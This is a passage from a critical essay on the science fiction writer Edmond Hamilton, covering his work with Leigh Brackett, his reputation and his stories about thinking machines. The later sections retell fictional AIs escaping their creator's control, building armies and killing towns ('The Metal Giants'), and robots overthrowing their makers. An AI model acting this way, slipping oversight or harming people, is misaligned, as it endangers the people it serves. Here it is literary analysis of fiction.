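Brackett was the more polished writer from the start. Williamson thought her work had "a smoother literary finish than his ever did", a judgment that includes Hamilton's late novels. The couple tried to collaborate soon after the wedding, when *Startling Stories* ordered a 40,000-word novel from her. She wrote two chapters and showed them to him. He liked them and asked what happened next, and she said she didn't know. He was appalled, and they gave up the collaboration.

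After that, Hamilton and his wife, Leigh Brackett, helped each other informally. Hamilton told Truesdale and McGuire that she had done more for him than he had for her. When he was busy with comics and stuck on a story, he would call her over and tell her that nobody else could write the scene. She also wrote three chapters of *The Valley of Creation* (*Startling Stories*, July 1948), a sword-and-sorcery novel with a scientific explanation at the end. When the editor Robert Lowndes told Hamilton that one part was the high point of the book, Hamilton replied that his wife had written it.

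He helped her mostly with structure. When she was stuck halfway through *The Sword of Rhiannon*, he read it and told her she should have put another character aboard the ship in chapter four. She was furious, but he was right, and she rewrote everything that followed. Over the years, she learned to plan and he stopped outlining.

Hamilton and Brackett's only credited collaboration is "Stark and the Star Kings", which they wrote for Harlan Ellison's never-completed anthology *The Last Dangerous Visions* and which appeared in 2005. It combines his galactic kingdoms with her hero Eric John Stark, a combination the Encyclopedia calls lame. Hamilton wrote the half about Stark, and Brackett wrote the half about the Star Kings.

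Other claims about their unsigned work are much less certain. In *The Iris of Your Eye*, the librarian John Grayshaw, writing as chimeradave (2026), quotes a 2007 article by Bertil Falk, who had visited the couple. Falk says he was told that Hamilton wrote only the first of the seven Captain Future novelettes of 1950 and 1951, and that Brackett wrote the rest from his synopses. If so, Brackett deserves much of the credit for some of the best-liked stories in the series, which appeared under Hamilton's name alone.

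The timing is plausible, since Hamilton was very busy with comics in those years. But Falk published the claim about thirty years after Hamilton and his wife had died. When Truesdale and McGuire asked about collaboration, Hamilton readily credited her with three chapters of one novel, and it would be strange to forget six novelettes. He may have kept quiet about work sold under his name, or Falk may have misunderstood how much she did. Without manuscripts or letters, the usual credit to Hamilton should stand, but it remains uncertain.

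Falk also says that Hamilton expanded two of Brackett's Stark stories in 1964, as *The Secret of Sinharat* and *People of the Talisman*. *Leigh Brackett's Tales of Planetary Romance* (2017) says only that Brackett expanded them "possibly with the assistance" of her husband, and neither account offers proof.

### Exclamation marks and Big Thinks

Complaints about Hamilton's style began early. In June 1934, *Weird Tales* printed a letter from Margaret St. Clair, a reader in Berkeley, who said the prospect of another Hamilton story made her want to scream and bite her nails. "His style is nothing but exclamation marks," she wrote, and his idea of drama was a fantastic number of light-speeds. She called him "science-fiction at its worst" and asked for more by Clark Ashton Smith, whose tales she found self-contained and jewel-like. Deep Cuts' *Her Letters To Clark Ashton Smith* (2022) reproduces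 the letter.

St. Clair later became a prolific science fiction writer, and her complaint is accurate about much of what Hamilton was publishing. She could not have known that he had written a story about the horrors of a Mars expedition the year before. Williamson conceded that the early stories "may have been crude", but he argued that they moved fast and that their ideas were still fresh, though a reader who had already read about thirty-six captured suns could reasonably disagree about the freshness.

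Later critics have been kinder, mainly because they could read more of his work. Gunn was startled to discover that the "world wrecker" was also a "skillful and sensitive author" of realistic fiction about the near future. The Encyclopedia objects to his early plotting but argues that his range was much wider than people realized. It contrasts him with E. E. Smith, who never adjusted to the postwar market, and concludes that Hamilton "took Space Opera seriously enough to make it good." This is the fairest verdict, because it recognizes both that he improved and that he kept writing adventure stories.

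Hamilton never treated his early work as an embarrassment. He admitted that science fiction had advanced in literary quality and technique, but told Truesdale and McGuire that he still preferred the old stories. When they asked about never winning a major modern award, he said that he would be delighted to get one, but that voters were not much impressed by adventure fiction without "Big Thinks" in it. "If they can understand every word of it then it can't be great," he said. "Big Thinks" comes from H. G. Wells's *The Island of Doctor Moreau*, in which an ape-man prefers them to small thinks about food and water.

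The joke is a good one and a partial explanation. It suits the Starwolf books, but "What's It Like Out There?" is a serious story in plain language. It did not lose a Hugo to another story, because the first Hugos, in 1953, had no category for short fiction.

### Honors and reprints

Hamilton and Brackett were joint guests of honor at the 1964 World Science Fiction Convention, Pacificon II. A recording of their speeches survives, and Thomas, in *In Their Own Words*, calls it his favorite of all their interviews. Hamilton was also a guest of honor at several smaller conventions, and he entered the First Fandom Hall of Fame in 1976. He told Truesdale and McGuire that he had once been nominated for a Hugo, but Fancyclopedia lists no such nomination during his lifetime. In 1996 his Captain Future story *Red Sun of Danger* was a finalist for the Retro Hugo for best novel of 1945.

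Haffner Press, a small publisher in Michigan, began issuing his collected stories in 2009, along with a set of the Captain Future novels. The volumes are large hardcovers in printings of 1,000 copies. The stories run roughly in order of publication, so the first four volumes contain only early work, and a reader who starts at the beginning will reach the kind of writing St. Clair complained about long before the kind Gunn admired. In Kinsman, Ohio, where the couple lived for many years, the local historical society held a day in their honor in two consecutive years, and visitors walked to Hamilton's grave at dusk to drink a toast.

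Glen Cadigan's biography of Hamilton appeared in the comics magazine *Alter Ego*, issue 187, in March 2024. According to SFcrowsnest's *Alter Ego #187 March 2024 (magazine review)*, Cadigan shows how Hamilton and many of his contemporaries have faded into obscurity and gone out of print. The large publishers that once sold Hamilton in paperback have let his work go out of print, but small presses have reissued it. Armchair Fiction alone reissued 24 of his magazine stories and short novels between 2011 and 2023, most of them bound with another writer's work.

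## What did Hamilton's stories say about thinking machines?

Hamilton wrote about artificial minds from his first year in print, and most of them before Captain Future aimed to conquer or destroy. The one he described most fully is the metal brain of "The Metal Giants", his third published story. Readers of *Weird Tales* loved it in December 1926, and in 1932 the Swanson Book Co. sold it as a mimeographed pamphlet. According to the notes in Author Wars' *The Metal Giants*, the publisher worked from a defective magazine, and a page or so is missing. The website HILOBROW serialized the story in nine parts between May and July 2026, with AI-generated illustrations.

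### The brain that did not answer

*The Metal Giants* (Hamilton, 1926) begins at Juston University, where Detmold, a professor of electrochemistry, announces that he has made an artificial brain. He believes that sensations reach the brain as electrical vibrations, and that consciousness is their effect on the material they act upon. Other experimenters have tried to grow a brain from living cells, but Detmold builds his from metal, with an atomic structure that he claims resembles a living brain's. He tries one electrical frequency after another until it shows faint signs of awareness. The newspapers mock him. When three eminent scientists arrive for a demonstration, he sends them away because he has just had a new idea, and the university forces him out.

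Detmold shows his proof to Lanier, a young English instructor who is probably his only friend. At this stage the brain is a ten-inch egg of black metal with a single lens. Behind the lens is an artificial retina that works like selenium, whose electrical resistance changes with the light. Detmold shines a flashlight at it, and after a few seconds a shutter clicks shut. He explains that the thing "hates bright light" and asks whether closing the shutter isn't intelligence.

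This is weak evidence, since a light-sensitive cell wired to a shutter could do the same without a mind. Lanier doesn't think his friend is faking, but he is uneasy. He asks whether Detmold has considered an intelligence with "no controlling, directing power, a brain without a soul". Detmold dismisses this as theology and leaves for a farmhouse in West Virginia, without telling even Lanier where he is going.

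Four years later Lanier finds Detmold's diary, which describes the brain's education. Detmold made the brain larger and gave it two eyes, an ear and a pair of flexible arms. Then he found a way to produce the vibrations inside the metal, so the brain no longer needed outside current. He taught it to read, starting with children's picture books. It read scientific works with unvarying attention and rejected all fiction and poetry. It didn't respond to speech or written messages, so he gave up on conversation and taught it to copy his experiments. Eventually it succeeded at an experiment that had baffled him and everyone else.

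Detmold decided that he and the brain had no common ground except science. But Hamilton leaves open the possibility that the brain understood him and chose not to reply, since a mind that can follow a physics book can presumably read a note. Detmold also guessed at the brain's feelings from its behavior. At the university he said that it hated light, but he later came to believe that it was free of love, hate and fear.

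He then fell ill and spent more than a month in a Pittsburgh hospital. When he came home, sawed pieces of steel lay about the laboratory and the brain was gone. He thought someone might have stolen it, but after days of searching he found it in a clearing in the hills, floating a few inches above the ground among machines it had built for itself. One of them sucked up ordinary earth and poured out molten metal. The brain raised a small globe and sprayed him with a yellow gas, which dissolved some of the bones in two of his fingers.

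### Why does it kill?

By July the brain commands 22 walking giants, each about three hundred feet tall. They surround Stockton, a small steel town, and spend nearly an hour driving its people toward the center before releasing the gas. Hamilton makes clear that the killing is deliberate, but he never gives a reason for it. The brain doesn't need the town's steel, because it can make all the metal it wants from soil. It doesn't occupy the buildings or make any demands.

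The characters supply their own explanations of the machines' motives. In Hamilton's fifth chapter, the federal government announces that anarchists or foreign agents are probably operating the machines. The government still believes there are men inside them even after the gas has killed nine-tenths of the troops defending Wheeling. Detmold's diary foresees a metal horde that will overrun the earth and perhaps spread to other planets, but Hamilton calls these entries "wild speculations". Lanier suddenly realizes how soulless the brain is when he sees it on its shining platform. But all he can actually see is a dark egg with two thin arms, and he had suggested four years earlier that it might have no soul.

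World conquest is a reasonable guess, since the giants destroy every town on their way north, but the brain never communicates with anyone to confirm it. Detmold might have been able to explain more, but he and Lanier never speak again. In Dark Worlds Quarterly's summary, Detmold dies in Lanier's arms, but in Hamilton's text Lanier finds him already dead at the foot of a tree.

### Servants too weak to rebel

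Detmold also tries to work out how the brain controls its servants. Metal globes with six tentacles do the building. He examines some that the brain has left behind and finds that they can only turn outside commands into action. He believes that the giants' cylindrical bodies, however, contain lesser artificial brains, and he writes bitterly that the brain has been careful not to repeat his mistake by making them powerful enough to revolt.

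He never opens a giant to check. When the brain dies, the giants in sight collapse at once, so they clearly depend on its commands. But they would also collapse if they had no minds of their own. If they do have limited minds, the brain may simply have had no use for cleverer giants. The man who suggests that the brain fears a rebellion may think so because his own creation has just rebelled.

This obedience is a weakness, because a machine that acts on any command will work for whoever sends one. Detmold's last diary entry breaks off as he wonders whether he could control the globes by radio. Two weeks later, Lanier sees a wheel at least fifty feet taller than the giants roll over a ridge, with Detmold at the controls in its hub. Lanier concludes that Detmold has made the globes build it.

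The wheel flattens one giant. Another wraps its arms around the spokes, plucks Detmold from the hub and throws him against a tree. "Without the controlling hand of its builder", the wheel topples and crushes both the giant and the brain. Detmold had meant to strike at the center, but the successful blow is an accident, which the giant causes by trying to protect its master. Hamilton's wording recalls Lanier's question about a mind with no controlling power, though here the thing out of control is an ordinary machine.

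Hamilton had used a similar reversal in "Across Space", a serial that *Weird Tales* finished printing a month earlier. Its Martians, hiding beneath Easter Island, keep a race of androids as slaves and direct them by telepathy. *Dark Worlds Quarterly* reports that the heroes take control of the androids with their own minds and use them to defeat the Martians.

### Frankenstein, Wells and *R.U.R.*

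The story's main literary debt is to Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*. As Detmold stumbles home with his injured hand, the word "Frankenstein" beats through his mind. Dark Worlds Quarterly finds the novel at the core of nearly all the robot stories in *Weird Tales*, and complains that they mistakenly give the scientist's name to the monster. Here the name could refer to either, and it suits Detmold very well. Like Shelley's scientist, he works in secret, falls ill after his triumph and loses track of what he has made. But Shelley's creature reads *Paradise Lost* and begs its maker for a companion, while Hamilton's rejects poetry and doesn't answer a note.

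Dark Worlds Quarterly traces Hamilton's usual invasion plot to H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds* (1898) and compares the shrieking giants to Wells's Martian tripods. It also quotes a passage in which one Martian machine assembles another like itself, while a small digging machine works nearby, apparently with no Martian directing it. The debt is easy to believe, since Hamilton told Truesdale and McGuire that he "totally admired" Wells.

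There is much less evidence that Hamilton drew on Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". *Hugo's Robots*, an essay on the robot stories in Hugo Gernsback's magazines, points out that Čapek's robots are actually androids, who rebel against their creators. Hamilton never uses the word "robot" in "The Metal Giants". The brain in that story is a single experiment, not a manufactured worker, and Hamilton could just as easily have taken the idea of a creation rebelling against its maker from Shelley.

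Čapek's play had already put artificial beings on stage who could think well enough to revolt, which weakens Famous and Forgotten Fiction's claim that "The Metal Giants" introduced artificial intelligence to science fiction. Hamilton was early, but a claim that he was first needs to be narrower, perhaps limited to a conscious mind made entirely of metal.

### Living brains can be cold too

In his next important machine story, "The Comet Doom" (*Amazing Stories*, January 1928), Hamilton put living brains into metal bodies. According to the detailed retelling in Amazing Stories' *Amazing Histories, January 1928*, the inhabitants of a comet have come to depend so heavily on machines that they have moved their brains into metal cylinders with four legs, four tentacles and a cube for a head. The bodies run on radioactive elements, which are running out, so the comet people plan to pull the Earth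 out of its orbit and take what they need. Unlike the metal brain, they learn to communicate with humans, and they tell two men stranded on an island where they come from.

One of the men, named Hanley in Theme Ontology's *The Comet Doom story*, lets the invaders put his brain into a metal body. He keeps his human sympathies, and at the last minute he shuts down the machine that is moving the Earth. The reviewer for Amazing Stories finds this ending arbitrary because the push of a lever saves the world. The ending is abrupt, but it follows from the premise. Although Hanley has the same kind of body as the invaders, he saves the Earth because he still cares about the people on it.

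"The Man Who Evolved" (*Wonder Stories*, April 1931) has no thinking machines. Dr. John Pollard has built a chamber that concentrates cosmic rays, and each fifteen minutes he spends inside advances him through fifty million years of human evolution. He persuades two old college friends to work the controls. The first treatment gives him a magnificent body and a sharper mind. The second leaves him with a huge bald head, a frail body and hardly any emotions. After the third he wants to enslave humanity and turn the Earth into his laboratory.

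His friends cannot stop him, but *Pre-Campbell SF Challenge*, from Adventures Fantastic, notes that his intentions change as he evolves, and he loses interest in ruling anyone. Further treatments turn him into a great naked brain that lives on pure energy and has only curiosity left. He insists on one more session, which reduces him to a pool of protoplasm.

Pollard becomes as cold as the metal brain, although he began as a human being and has no metal parts. In both stories Hamilton connects the danger with intellect that has lost, or never had, ordinary feelings. But Pollard is most dangerous about halfway through, so the story doesn't support the idea that a greater mind must always be a greater threat. Nothing in the earlier story indicates that the metal brain, which cared only for science, also wanted the Earth for a laboratory.

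Hamilton's later machine villains are easier to understand. In "Corsairs of the Cosmos" (*Weird Tales*, April 1934), robots that have slowly developed minds overthrow their makers, conquer a galaxy and begin stealing suns from another. In "Child of Atlantis" (*Weird Tales*, December 1937), a telepathic robot rules an island of shipwrecked people. According to Dark Worlds Quarterly, the people of Atlantis built the robot, then tried to destroy it when it grew too powerful, and it destroyed Atlantis instead. Because its makers attacked first, the robot had a motive that the metal brain lacked. The hero beats it by filling his own mind with the false idea that he is an agent of surviving Atlanteans. This deception breaks the robot's mental hold long enough for him to throw an ax at its head.

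### Grag, Otho and Simon Wright

Two years later, while he was arguing with his editors about Captain Future, Hamilton gave artificial beings a different role. The robot Grag, the android Otho and the living brain Simon Wright bring up a human orphan who becomes a hero, whereas the artificial mind in "The Metal Giants" attacks the man who brought it up. Wright, like the comet people, is a brain that has outlived its body, but he uses his knowledge to help the boy.

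Hamilton himself turned Otho from a living crystal into an android. He may have done this more for the sake of the story than because of any new opinion about machines. A series hero needs companions who can talk and act, and it is hard to give a crystal much to do. Still, Hamilton evidently saw no difficulty in asking teenage readers to like a robot and an android.

Captain Future often gets credit for popularizing the distinction between a robot, made of metal, and an android, made of something like flesh. This is plausible. Čapek had used "robot" for artificial people of flesh, and Hamilton had earlier kept the two types in separate stories, such as "Across Space" and "The Metal Giants". Grag, a robot, and Otho, an android, appeared together in novel after novel, which made the difference easy to learn. But other writers were also using both types, so the pairing alone doesn't show that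 readers learned the distinction from Hamilton.

### Did he mean them as warnings?

*Weird Tales* encouraged its readers to take such stories seriously. In an early editorial, quoted in Dark Worlds Quarterly, Otis Adelbert Kline declared that everyone who wrote about future science was a prophet and that many of the prophecies would come true.

Hamilton made no such claim for himself. When Truesdale and McGuire asked him in 1976 whether science fiction should have a role in society, he said it was a hard question and that his offhand answer was no. He then conceded that satire in science fiction had helped bring about "real social changes", and said he didn't want to be dogmatic either way. He also thought science fiction had helped people get used to the idea of space travel. When he was young, "fly to the moon" was a common expression for the impossible, and he hadn't heard anyone use it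 that way for a long time.

He was equally modest about prediction. A Swedish fan had pointed out that the Captain Future stories put the first moon landing in 1970, only a year late, and asked whether he had believed it. "I don't think I really did," Hamilton recalled saying. He had thought the year 2000 too remote for his readers to imagine, so he chose a date thirty years earlier. He did expect people to reach the moon eventually, just not in his lifetime. So he could believe in an invention and still choose its date to suit the story. His remarks about the moon don't show whether he believed in thinking machines, which neither he nor the interviewers brought up.

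In one of his stories, the warning about machines is a fraud. In "The Reign of the Robots" (*Wonder Stories*, December 1931), a society opposed to mechanization gives a rich man named Grant Perry a drug that will supposedly send him ten thousand years into the future. He finds robots with ray weapons ruling an underground city, escapes, and promises the society twenty million dollars to prevent this from happening. Then he runs into a woman he thought he had left in the future. The city was a fake in Wisconsin. *Hugo's Robots* calls the fake robots "a disappointing cheat", which is a fair description of the ending, but the story shows that Hamilton could see the robot menace as a tale for frightening people into paying. Still, he didn't simply mock the society, because Perry lets it keep the money and marries the woman.

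"The Metal Giants" is closer to a warning, since Lanier tells Detmold that he is "very near forbidden ground". But the plot depends on Detmold's practical mistakes, not on his breaking a sacred law. He works alone under a false name, gives the brain arms and its own source of power, and then leaves it unattended for more than a month while he is in the hospital. Other people share the blame, because ridicule drove him to work in secret when, according to the narrator, his idea deserved a fair hearing. When he finally understands the danger, he doesn't go to Stockton for help, partly because he knows that nobody there would believe him.

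Hamilton's warning in the story is mainly about secrecy and carelessness, and he probably took it from *Frankenstein* along with much of the plot. He doesn't turn against machinery in general. Detmold needs a machine to stop the brain, and in the last scene Lanier looks down at the ruins of Stockton and imagines its people coming back to rebuild with steam shovels and riveters.
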